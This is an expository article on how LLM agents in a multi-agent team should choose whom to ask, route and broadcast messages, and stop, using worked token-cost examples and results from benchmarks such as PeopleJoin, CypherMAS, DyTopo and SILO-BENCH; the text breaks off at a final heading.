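Suppose the order agent estimates from past holds that the probability is 0.5 for finance, 0.3 for customs and 0.2 for legal. To use the fewest tokens on average, it should divide each colleague's probability by the number of tokens needed to ask that colleague, and start with the highest result. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives this rule for finding an object hidden in one of several boxes, and traces it to an exercise in a 1957 book by Richard Bellman.

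To see why it works, take any order of asking and look at two neighbours in it, A and B. Let *R* be the probability that the agent still has no answer when it reaches them. It always pays for the first of the two, but pays for the second only if the first didn't have the answer:

A first: R × cost(A) + (R − P(A)) × cost(B)

B first: R × cost(B) + (R − P(B)) × cost(A)

Swapping A and B doesn't affect the agents earlier in the order, or those later, which are asked only if both A and B have failed. The terms with *R* add up to the same amount on both lines, so putting A first uses fewer tokens on average when P(A) × cost(B) is greater than P(B) × cost(A). Dividing both sides by cost(A) × cost(B) gives the rule that A goes first if P(A)/cost(A) is greater than P(B)/cost(B). Any order that breaks this rule contains an adjacent pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair saves tokens. Repeating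 this leads to the sorted order, so no other order uses fewer tokens.

In the example, each question and its answer use 500 tokens, so the agent should ask finance, then customs, then legal. It asks one question with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.3 and three with probability 0.2, for an average of 1.7 questions and 850 tokens. A question and its reply take two rounds, so the average wait is 3.4 rounds. The reverse order would average 2.3 questions and 1,150 tokens. Asking all three at once would take only two rounds but use 1,500 tokens.

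Sometimes a colleague less likely to have the answer should come first. If finance always sent the customer's full payment history, asking it would use 1,500 tokens, and its ratio would fall below those of the other two. Asking customs, then legal, then finance would then use 1,600 tokens on average, while asking finance first would use 1,850.

The rule so far assumes that a colleague who has the answer always gives it. Lidbetter also covers searches that can miss the object. In that case, the agent multiplies the probability that a colleague has the answer by the chance that the colleague would then produce it, and lowers that probability after each failure. Suppose each colleague overlooks the relevant record half the time. After a "no" from finance, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent asks customs next, at 0.3. If customs also says "no", its weight falls to 0.15, and the agent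 returns to finance before trying legal, at 0.2. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. A language model may well repeat its answer to a repeated question, so the agent should reword it.

The rule can also fail when its assumptions don't hold. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) uses it only as a rule of thumb for a robot looking for household objects. The effort of checking a shelf depends on where the robot is standing, and one object can count as being on several neighbouring shelves. Asking agents raises similar problems, because every reply lengthens the sender's context, so the next step takes more compute, and several colleagues may have the answer.

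Referrals make a bigger difference. Suppose ten agents are equally likely to have placed the hold. Asking them one by one takes 5.5 questions on average, or 2,750 tokens. If an eleventh agent keeps a log of who placed each hold, the order agent can ask it who placed this one and then ask that agent for the reason, which takes two questions, or 1,000 tokens. The rule would put the agent with the log last, because it has no chance of knowing the reason itself.

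### Questions that depend on each other

The rule is for choosing among agents that might answer the same question. For the question about Friday, the stock agent must come first, however cheap or reliable the transport agent is, because the transport agent needs details from the stock agent.

A program can work out such an order if it is given a list of which questions depend on which answers. *Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the subtasks as a graph and uses topological sorting to run each one after everything it depends on. In the shipping example, this puts stock before transport, while the question about the hold can be asked at any point, including at the same time as the question to stock.

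The agent often can't list all the questions in advance, because one answer determines what to ask next. RopMura's planner therefore proposes several sub-questions, sends one, checks whether the original question can now be answered, and repeats if it can't. Wu, Li and colleagues compared this with splitting the question into parts at the start, and with sending the whole question to the selected agents once.

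| Method | HotpotQA: correct answers | HotpotQA: tokens | MultiHop-RAG: correct answers | MultiHop-RAG: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question, sent once | 73.8% | 64,528 | 82.2% | 7,424 |
| Split at the start | 73.0% | 84,875 | 75.7% | 24,469 |
| One sub-question at a time | 74.9% | 113,183 | 85.0% | 32,885 |

Both sets of questions require the agents to combine several documents. Planning one step at a time gave the best results, but it scored only one to three points higher than asking a single question, and it used nearly twice as many tokens on the first set and more than four times as many on the second. Splitting the question in advance did worse on both sets than not splitting it. A fixed plan can't change when an early answer is unexpected, so the order agent should read the stock agent's reply before it writes to transport, because the goods may not be in stock.

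The asking agent can sometimes remove the dependence by asking a broader question. If it asks the transport agent for every lorry that would arrive by Friday, from any warehouse, it no longer has to wait for the stock agent's reply. The answer will be longer, so the asking agent uses more tokens to save two rounds.

When an order must pass several independent checks, any one of which could stop it, the agent should start with the check that has the highest chance of stopping the order per token used. This follows from the same swapping argument. If finance blocks one order in ten, customs blocks one in fifty, and asking either takes the same number of tokens, the agent should ask finance first.

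### PeopleJoin and what came after it

Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025) introduced PeopleJoin, the best-known test of the whole task, from choosing colleagues to combining their answers, in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*. In each test, a language model plays the members of a fictitious organisation of 2 to 20 people. One member asks an agent a question, and the answer lies in tables that different people hold. The agent can search that member's documents and a directory of people, and can message anyone. It decides whom to contact, in what order, and what to ask them.

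The directory is deliberately imprecise. In 22% of the 500 questions, it lists one person as having data that somebody else has, and the agent has to follow the listed person's referral. In 25%, including some of the same questions, two people each hold half of a table. In 9%, nobody has the necessary data, and the right answer is that the agent can't find out.

A language model scores each answer as 0, 50 or 100. The benchmark also counts messages and words, and measures *precision*, the share of the people contacted who were needed, and *recall*, the share of the people needed whom the agent contacted. The results below are for GPT-4-turbo, the best of the three models tested.

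| Strategy | Answer score | Messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses whom to contact | 54.8 | 9.0 | 0.61 |
| Agent messages everyone once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 0.37 |
| Agent messages nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 | not applicable |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 | 1.00 |

The agent that chose its contacts reached most of the right people, with a recall of 0.89, but got little more than half of the available points. Its score fell to 38.0 on questions that required a referral. It scored 87.5 on unanswerable questions, but this may partly reflect a tendency to report failure, since an agent that always did so would score 100 on them. Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 imperfect answers. In 30% of them, the agent had answered wrongly after missing a relevant person. In 25%, a badly worded or overly specific question had led someone to conclude wrongly that they had nothing relevant, which is why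 it is worth asking a second, reworded question.

These scores come from GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, and current models are far more capable. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) studied a similar question with four OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. They took 18 customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, and varied only how the agent got access to the records and tools. In one version, a single known assistant controlled everything. In another, six specialists with uninformative names, such as Aster and Boreal, each controlled a part. The agent had to find out which specialist controlled what, and a specialist who couldn't help never referred it to one who could.

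Average success fell from 74% with the single assistant to 45% with the six specialists. GPT-5.2 lost 63 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 lost 11 each, too little to rule out chance with so few tasks. Newer models seem to handle the search much better, though the best still succeeded only 65% of the time. With specialists, an agent sent 5.4 to 7.3 questions per task to a recipient that couldn't answer, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 with the single assistant.

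As in PeopleJoin, agents had trouble even after they found the right colleague. Every model contacted at least 62% of the specialists it needed, but GPT-5.2 got only 27% of them to carry out the required step, while GPT-5.6 got 75%. In 72 of the 118 failures, the agent contacted the right specialist but still lacked a fact it needed. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the specialist, also a language model, answered badly. Either way, a designer should check that an agent's questions contain enough detail for the recipient to act on them.

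### Forwarding through several agents

If the order agent cannot message the finance agent directly, another agent has to forward its question. In the company simulated by Yu, Wang and colleagues, an agent that receives a task can delegate part of it to another agent, up to a fixed depth. Tasks succeeded much less often when they had to pass through several agents. Each agent rewrites the request, and may leave out a detail that the next one needs or add text that misleads it.

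*CypherMAS*, the test with encrypted messages, removes the rewriting and measures only whether agents can pass messages along. Each agent has an encrypted message and knows which other agent has the key. The message passes from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches that agent, and the decoded text comes back the same way. All the agents do this at once, so each also has to forward and decode messages for others.

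Kostromin and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models, from 4 billion to 753 billion parameters, on four graphs of up to 25 agents. They placed each key as far as possible from its box. At 2*d* messages for a request over *d* steps, the minimum is 600 for the ring and 624 for the chain. The other two graphs have much shorter routes:

- In the star, 23 of the 24 outer agents have their key with another outer agent, two steps away, so each needs 4 messages. The remaining outer agent's key is with the middle agent, and the middle agent's key is with an outer one. These two need 2 messages each. The total is 23 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 96.
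- In a bipartite graph, the agents form two groups, and lines run only between the groups. Every key is two steps away, so the minimum is 25 × 4 = 100.

The table shows the share of agents whose text was decoded, followed by the number of messages sent. Each figure is an average over three runs in which the agents filled in fixed fields for each message.

| Model | Star (minimum 96) | Bipartite (100) | Ring (600) | Chain (624) |
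|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100%, 96 | 100%, 100 | 97%, 729 | 91%, 1,248 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100%, 96 | 100%, 100 | 69%, 600 | 87%, 581 |
| Gemma4-31B | 100%, 96 | 100%, 100 | 89%, 597 | 85%, 601 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100%, 96 | 100%, 120 | 75%, 702 | 55%, 553 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100%, 96 | 99%, 99 | 57%, 624 | 36%, 549 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8%, 30 | 9%, 33 | 0%, 142 | 5%, 159 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12%, 174 | 5%, 172 | 0%, 2,049 | 3%, 1,692 |

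Some counts, such as Gemma4-31B's 597 messages on the ring, are below the minimum because some agents never got their text, so the messages that would have completed their requests are missing. A low count indicates efficiency only if every agent succeeded.

Five models forwarded perfectly on the star, and all five got worse on the long routes. Small error rates add up over many steps. If agents handled each step correctly 99% of the time, a four-step request would succeed 96% of the time, but a 24-step request only 79%. Qwen3.6-27B's 57% success rate on the ring corresponds to about 97.7% per step. At that rate, it would have completed only about 91% of the star's four-step requests, but it made no mistakes there. So long routes probably also make each step harder, perhaps because every agent has to handle more traffic from other agents.

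On the ring, the models made these kinds of errors:

| Model | Sent in a wrong direction | Dropped | Duplicates | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 729 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 1 | 24 | 600 |
| Gemma4-31B | 3 | 0 | 8 | 597 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 0 | 85 | 702 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 1 | 35 | 624 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 27 | 30 | 142 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 349 | 61 | 1,684 | 2,049 |

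The two weakest models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3.5-4B kept repeating the same messages until it reached the limit of 2,048. The gpt-oss models couldn't send several messages in one turn, so when two requests arrived together, they handled one and discarded the other. On the star, where every message passes through the middle agent, gpt-oss-120b dropped 22 requests in a run of 30 messages. GLM-5.2 sent about 130 more messages than necessary on the ring, and the three kinds of error account for only seven of them. Some of the rest may be questions about routes, which the agents were allowed to ask their neighbours.

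In a second version, agents wrote their messages in ordinary prose. This raised average success for seven of the eleven models and lowered it for four. Qwen3.8-27B went from 55% to 96% on the chain, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 69% to 99% on the ring. Gemma4-31B fell from 89% to 77% on the ring, and Qwen3.6-27B from 100% to 85% on the star. The number of messages also rose for some models and fell for others. On the chain, GLM-5.2's count fell from 1,248 to 573, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 581 to 1,139. Most models had only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Neither format was better in general, so a designer has to test both with the model in question.

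The graph had a larger and more consistent effect. At list prices, a run with GLM-5.2 and fixed fields cost $12.80 on the chain and $0.39 on the star. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which has about one-eightieth of the parameters, cost $1.16 on the chain, where almost none of its agents succeeded. If the order agent often needs finance, connecting the two directly will probably help more than using a better model for the agents in between.

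## Sending one message to several agents or to all

An agent that can message several other agents directly can ask them all the same question at once. It may get its answer sooner, but every extra recipient has to read the question, and most will reply.

### Counting the tokens

The shipping question takes two exchanges, one to find the goods and one to find a lorry. Each exchange lasts two rounds, one for the question and one for the replies. In the table, each request an agent receives counts as 200 tokens and each reply as 300. The multicast and broadcast figures are based on the order agent sending both questions to the whole group and every recipient answering, even if only to say that it can't help.

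| Move | Tokens read per exchange | Tokens read in both exchanges | Tokens written in both exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicast to stock, then to transport | 200 + 300 = 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multicast to stock and transport | 2 × 200 + 2 × 300 = 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Broadcast, replies to the order agent only | 5 × 200 + 5 × 300 = 2,500 | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| Broadcast, replies visible to all | 5 × 200 + 5 × 5 × 300 = 8,500 | 17,000 | 3,400 |

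With visible replies, each of the five replies reaches five agents: the order agent and the four other colleagues. The two forms of broadcast differ only in how much the agents read. A sender writes a message once however many agents receive it, so the agents write 2 × (200 + 5 × 300) = 3,400 tokens in both forms.

An exchange with *n* colleagues requires agents to read 500*n* tokens in total if replies go only to the asker, and 200*n* + 300*n*² if everyone sees them. For ten colleagues, the totals are 5,000 and 32,000 tokens. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth as the number of agents increases. It reports that teams of five agents reviewing code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of this was context the agents did not use.

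*BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with a broadcast pattern in which a lead agent sends the same message to the whole group. The other agents don't know about each other and reply only to the lead, so the number of messages doesn't grow with the square of the number of agents.

In the shipping example, sending to a group doesn't normally bring the answer sooner, because the transport agent can't reply usefully until the stock agent has. But if the transport agent sees the stock agent's reply, it can look up a lorry without waiting for a second question, and the customer gets an answer in the fourth round instead of the fifth. If the customs, finance and legal agents stay silent, this takes 1,000 + 2 × 1,500 = 4,000 tokens of reading.

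Independent questions benefit more from being sent to several agents at once. Asking finance, customs and legal together about the unexplained hold uses 650 more tokens on average than asking them in order (850 tokens), but saves 1.4 rounds. That is probably worthwhile if the customer is waiting in a chat window, but not if the answer goes into an overnight report. The saving can be smaller in practice because the lead agent in Crawford and colleagues' design waits for every reply, so one slow agent delays the rest.

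### Reading the same text again

The table counts each message once per recipient, but a message stays in the recipient's context after it arrives. *Beyond Context Limits* (2025) explains that most interfaces to language models take a conversation as a list of messages, and that the program resends the whole list at every turn. If an agent takes ten more steps after first reading a 300-token reply, its model processes that reply eleven times, or 3,300 tokens in all.

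*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) gives a formula for the length of the input at step *k*, when the agent keeps everything it has written:

I(k) = I(0) + G(1) + G(2) + … + G(k − 1)

Here I(0) is the starting input and G(j) is the number of tokens the agent generated at step *j*. Messages from other agents lengthen the input in the same way. Because the input grows steadily, the total input over all steps grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) also describes. For example, an agent that starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 500 at each step reads 32,500 tokens over ten steps and 115,000 over twenty.

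After the two broadcasts with visible replies, the six agents' contexts hold a total of 17,000 tokens of received messages. If each agent then takes one more step, their models process all 17,000 again, compared with only 1,000 after the two unicasts.

Waking an agent also uses compute. To answer a 200-token question, the legal agent's model has to process its instructions and everything else in its context. If each agent's context holds 10,000 tokens, a broadcast to five agents requires processing 50,000 tokens before any of them replies, far more than the messages themselves contain.

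Providers charge less for rereading when they have cached, or stored, the results of earlier processing. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), cached input costs the least, new input costs more, and output costs the most because the model generates it one token at a time. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) counts a cached token at one tenth of the price of a new input token, so rereading the 17,000 tokens would cost as much as 1,700 new ones. However, caching doesn't free space in the context or stop irrelevant replies from distracting the model.

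When a team has a fixed number of tokens, prompts and message histories also reduce how many are left for work. *PACE* (2026) subtracts the tokens used for these from the total, then divides the rest by the number of agents and the number of rounds. Suppose six agents share 24,000 tokens over four rounds, and each uses 2,000 in total on prompts and histories. That leaves 12,000 tokens for 24 turns, or 500 per turn. A single agent working in one turn would have 22,000.

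Designers who try to cut these costs should measure how many tokens the models read. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of removing agents or lines from a team. In one case, AgentPrune removed several lines from a star of six agents that solved school mathematics problems, but it also added a final agent that read everyone's output. The models then read about 2,800 more tokens per problem than the original 11,900, and accuracy fell slightly.

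### Three ways to choose a group

A multicast avoids much of this overhead if it reaches the right agents. The simplest method is to name the group in advance. A developer could define "compliance" as the customs and legal agents, and the order agent would address both by that name. In *BMW Agents*, a component called a matcher assigns each task to a group. It can go through the groups in turn or compare the meaning of the task with the groups' descriptions. Named groups suit work that always involves the same agents, but somebody has to update the lists when agents join or leave.

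Agents can also choose what they receive by subscribing to topics, as in AutoGen. The stock agent can publish a message under the topic "goods packed" without knowing who the subscribers are. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (2025) points out that the subscribers don't need to know the sender or keep checking for updates. If the company adds a warehouse-safety agent, that agent can subscribe without any change to the stock agent's instructions.

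Topics can fail without any error message. *Wactorz* (2026) describes a system in which language models write the agents' code and the agents communicate only through topics. Its dashboard checks for three faults: a topic that no agent reads, a subscription to a topic on which nothing has appeared, and a recipient that expects a field the messages don't contain. To prevent the third, the system stores a real message from each topic and shows it to the model that writes a new subscriber. For example, a model writing an agent to count the people in a camera's view can see that the camera's messages use a field called "person".

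Fixed labels also don't cover questions that nobody foresaw, such as who placed a hold. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent's subscription is therefore a description in ordinary language, included in its instructions. A program compares each message with these descriptions, using either embeddings or a language model, and picks the recipients. Agents can then receive messages on subjects that have no label, but the program may pick the wrong agents.

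### Matching needs to offers in DyTopo

The third method matches what some agents need with what others can offer. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this afresh in every round, which they present in *DyTopo*. The agents solve programming or mathematics problems in roles such as developer, researcher and tester, and a manager agent coordinates them. Each round has six steps:

1. The manager sets a goal for the round, such as checking the code against test cases.
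2. Each agent's model runs once. It writes a public message for the manager, a private message for other agents, a short description of what it needs, and another of what it can offer.
3. A small model converts every description into an embedding of 384 numbers. The program compares each agent's need with every other agent's offer by cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when the meanings are closer.
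4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program draws a line for this round from the agent with the offer to the agent with the need. At most three agents can send to any one recipient.
5. Once all the agents have finished, the program delivers the private messages along these lines. It puts the closest match first in the recipient's context for the next round.
6. The manager reads the public messages and either stops the work or sets the next goal.

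In one programming task, the tester needed the developer's code, and the developer offered a complete implementation. The two descriptions scored 0.77, so the program sent the code to the tester. In the shipping example, the transport agent would describe its need as "warehouse and packing time for this order", which should match the stock agent's offer. If the order agent described the same need, the program would send the stock agent's message to both, as a multicast. The stock agent would write the message without knowing who would receive it, so it couldn't adapt the wording to either recipient.

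Lu and colleagues compared DyTopo with three alternatives, using four models on four sets of problems. In the first alternative, four agents worked without communicating. In the second, the program drew about as many lines as DyTopo but placed them at random. The third was AgentScope, a framework with a fixed communication pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

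| Problems | No communication | Random lines | Fixed pattern | DyTopo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (basic programming) | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 82.6 |
| APPS (competition programming) | 32.5 | 32.7 | 36.1 | 40.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 57.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 26.8 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 43.9 |

DyTopo scored highest with every model on every set, averaging 10.2 points more than random lines and 7.2 more than the fixed pattern. Some of the individual leads were small, and on Omni-MATH, which had 70 problems, one answer changes the score by 1.4 points.

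The threshold also mattered a great deal. A low threshold connects nearly everyone and fills contexts with irrelevant messages, while a high one blocks useful messages too. These are the results for one model, MiMo-V2-Flash:

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 43.6 | 44.8 | 49.8 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 42.9 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 38.6 |

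DyTopo's scores for this model in the main comparison are the best in each row. On APPS, the fixed pattern scored 48.4, which DyTopo beat only at a threshold of 0.3. A designer without test problems for choosing the threshold should therefore expect a smaller gain, or none.

Part of DyTopo's lead may also come from stopping early. On HumanEval, its manager ended the work after 2.6 rounds on average, while the fixed pattern and random lines always ran for five, and extra rounds can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Stopping early also explains most of the saving in tokens. DyTopo used 9,453 tokens per problem, compared with 19,520 for the fixed pattern and 15,783 for random lines, but the per-round figures are closer, at about 3,600, 3,900 and 3,200 respectively.

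Other evidence suggests that choosing lines carefully may not help much. Zhang and colleagues compared their five methods with random removal of the same amount of structure. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points on average with the methods and by 0.44 with random removal. The methods' average includes one case in which a method cut an essential line in a chain and lost 86 points. With that method excluded, the other four gained about 0.2 points, while random removal lost about 0.5. These tests used small models, and on some tasks a single agent did about as well as the team, so there was little for good routing to improve.

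DyTopo's agents also all worked on the same problem, so the experiments don't show whether matching finds an agent with a fact that no other agent has.

### Unicast, broadcast and shared files compared

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams whose members did hold different information. Their benchmark, *SILO-BENCH*, appeared at ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics. It divides the data for each task equally among the agents, and every agent has to submit the answer for the data as a whole. The 30 tasks fall into three levels:

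- Level I tasks combine one result from each agent, such as the largest number that each of them holds.
- Level II tasks depend mainly on neighbouring pieces of data. In a running total, for example, each agent needs the sum of everything before its own piece.
- Level III tasks may require data from any agent to reach any other, as when the team sorts one long list.

The agents communicated through one of three channels: unicast messages, broadcasts to everyone, or a shared store where they could read and write files. They decided what to send and when, for up to 100 rounds. Three models, three channels and six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents made 54 configurations. Each configuration ran once on every task, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The table shows the percentage of agents that submitted the right answer.

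| Model | Channel | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Unicast | 62.9 | 39.9 | 11.5 |
| | Broadcast | 69.7 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
| | Shared files | 53.5 | 30.6 | 9.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Unicast | 34.9 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| | Broadcast | 19.6 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| | Shared files | 27.7 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Unicast | 27.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| | Broadcast | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
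| | Shared files | 25.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

No channel was best for every model and level. Over all levels, DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better with broadcast than with unicast (40.4% against 38.9%), while the other two models did better with unicast. The task also seems to matter. Unicast did best on Level II with all three models, and broadcast beat unicast on Level III, where every agent may need data from all the others. Several of these differences are only one or two percentage points, too small to trust from single runs.

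In these experiments, GPT-OSS-120B also generated about a quarter as many tokens with broadcast as with unicast, but Liu and colleagues counted only the tokens that agents wrote. If 100 agents each broadcast a 300-token message, together they write 30,000 tokens and read 100 × 99 × 300 = 2,970,000.

Team size had a larger effect than the channel. These are DeepSeek-V3.1's results, averaged over all three channels:

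| Agents | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Level II | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Level III | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The amount of data grew with the team, so larger teams had harder tasks. That doesn't explain the whole decline, because a single agent with all the data did better than the team at every size. For example, on Level III tasks with enough data for ten agents, GPT-OSS-120B solved 60% alone, whereas teams of ten scored 9%.

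Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. On Level I tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% on a measure that credits nearly correct answers, but only 62.0% on one that requires exact answers. In one run, an agent received the data from every other agent but submitted 619 instead of 620.

Their analysis of about 300 runs, roughly half of which failed, gives more mixed results. In 86 runs, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. In 112, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough other agents, in one case from only 28 of 100. In 90, the agents submitted different answers. Failing to gather the information was thus at least as common as failing to combine it, though many runs had more than one of these problems.

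Some of these failures look easy to prevent. The agents had tools for communicating and submitting answers but no calculator, and a program that did the arithmetic would avoid many of the wrong totals. A program could also refuse a submission until every necessary agent has reported. Liu and colleagues added a round in which agents planned their strategy before exchanging data. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and unicast, this raised success from 39.9% to 47.2% on Level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% on Level III.

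### Asking first or reporting everything

Agents can also share what they know before anyone asks. This worked well in the evacuation tasks, where each agent had only a few facts to share. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) investigated when sharing in advance stops working. In their main test, one agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another knows which code has come up. Together they may send at most 64 tokens.

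When the second agent asked about its code first, two versions of the model Qwen3.5 each got all 100 cases right. When the agent with the manual had to send a single report without knowing the code, a program that included as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers. The report had room for about seven entries and contained the needed one in only 29 cases, so the model that gave the final answer often had to guess. When the models chose the entries themselves, they sent fewer than would fit and got 66 and 69 cases right.

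Asking first beats reporting once only if the holder doesn't know what the other agent needs and can't send everything. Reporting once also scored 100 out of 100 when both agents knew the code, or when the limit was 1,024 tokens and the whole manual fitted. Writing the manual in hexadecimal digits, each covering four yes-or-no decisions, also made it short enough to send whole. Even the 64-entry manual then took no more than 33 tokens, and both methods solved all 50 sampled cases.

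Even when everything fits into a message, the recipient may still be unable to use it. The compact version of a 1,024-entry manual fitted within 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when its reasoning limit was raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

Asking also uses more computation, despite the shorter messages. With the 64-token limit, the larger model's exchanges delivered 28 tokens on average, compared with 61 for a single report, but they needed three model calls instead of one and used 12,203 tokens in total instead of 4,680. The method also depends on the agent asking a question. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than with a single report, with 35 correct answers compared with 37.

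Whichever method they use, agents should usually send facts rather than conclusions. In another test, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the specifications of the product. All 60 answers were right when the agents exchanged these details, but only 44 were right when they exchanged just their estimates of the probability that the product matched the order. For example, if there are two equally likely types of connector and each agent knows only the type ordered or the type on the product, both correctly report a 50% chance of a match, and exchanging those estimates doesn't tell them whether the types match. Probabilities were enough in a different test, where three sensors gave independent evidence about the same machine.

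Whether the other agents should report to the order agent at the start or wait to be asked depends on how much information they have. The finance, customs and legal agents can each report at the start whether they have placed a hold, because the answer is one line long. The stock agent can't usefully report its whole database, so the order agent should ask it about the goods in question. The reply should give the warehouse and the packing time, because the transport agent can do little with an estimate such as "Friday is 60% likely".

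### When to broadcast

Broadcast makes sense when the sender has no idea which colleague has the answer. If exactly one of *n* colleagues has it, and each is equally likely to, asking them in turn takes (*n* + 1)/2 questions on average, which uses 250(*n* + 1) tokens and *n* + 1 rounds. A broadcast with private replies uses 500*n* tokens and two rounds.

| Colleagues | One at a time: tokens | One at a time: rounds | Broadcast: tokens | Broadcast: rounds |
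|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 6 | 2,500 | 2 |
| 20 | 5,250 | 21 | 10,000 | 2 |

The broadcast always uses less than twice as many tokens of message text, and it saves more time as the group grows. It can also compensate for agents that are poor at finding the right agent to contact. In Cheng and colleagues' network, where agents see only their neighbours, agents solved 40.6% of tasks when every request went to all neighbours, compared with 5.2% when they chose the recipients themselves.

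Broadcasting also makes sense in a small group, because choosing recipients takes tokens too. In *MASBench*, GPT-5-nano used more tokens on deciding whether and whom to message than on the messages themselves. With two or three other agents whose contexts are short, sending a question to all of them may use fewer tokens than choosing who should receive it.

Broadcast is also right when everyone needs the same fact, such as when the customer cancels the order. A 200-token announcement to five colleagues adds up to 1,000 tokens of reading, the same as five unicasts, but the order agent writes it only once and can't forget anyone. The announcement should say that no reply is needed, since five 300-token acknowledgements would add 1,500 tokens of reading, or 7,500 if each went to everyone. The agent should check the order number before sending, because a mistaken cancellation would reach all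 five colleagues at once.

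## Ending the exchange

The exchange may not be over when the order agent tells the customer that the order can ship by Friday, because a team makes three separate decisions about stopping. An agent can decide that it has nothing more to send for now, an agent can submit an answer, and something has to halt the whole system, after which no agent acts again.

In *SILO-BENCH*, the benchmark with divided data, an agent that calls `wait` pauses until the next round. An agent that calls `submit_result` gives its final answer. The run halts when every agent has submitted, or after 100 rounds. In other systems, one agent's decision to stop or submit also ends the run. One of the systems compared in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) halts as soon as its coordinator stops. In the teams that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, only the lead agent can submit,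 and its submission ends the work for everyone.

Merging the decisions can cause problems. In *SILO-BENCH*, an agent that has submitted receives no more messages and takes no more turns, so it can't correct its answer or help anyone who still needs its data. Of the 112 analysed runs in which an agent submitted too early, 67 ended with conflicting answers, compared with 23 of the other 190 or so. Liu and colleagues suggest that submitting early leads to conflicting answers, though hard tasks may cause both. In the shipping example, the stock agent should go idle after replying but stay available, because the order agent may need to ask about a second warehouse.

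### Why an idle team may not have finished

A simple rule for halting is to stop when every agent is idle. This fails if a message is still on its way:

| Time | Event | Order agent | Stock agent | Messages in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The order agent sends its question and ends its turn | Idle | Idle | 1 |
| 1 s | A monitor finds every agent idle | Idle | Idle | 1 |
| 2 s | The question reaches the stock agent | Idle | Working | 0 |
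| 5 s | The stock agent sends its reply and ends its turn | Idle | Idle | 1 |
| 6 s | The reply reaches the order agent | Working | Idle | 0 |

If the monitor halts the system at one second, the stock agent never receives the question. The usual definition of termination in computer science therefore requires, as Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri put it, that all processes be passive and all channels empty.

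If one program runs all the agents and delivers all their messages, it can check both conditions at the same moment. This is harder when the agents run on different machines or belong to different companies. If a monitor checks them one by one, the stock agent may report that it is idle just before the order agent sends its question and then reports that it is idle too.

A timer doesn't solve the problem either. *GroupChat Internals*, part of the documentation for the Swarms agent framework, describes a group chat that ends when nobody has posted for a set time. The documentation warns that a short limit can cut off agents that are still composing a reply.

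### Counting acknowledgements

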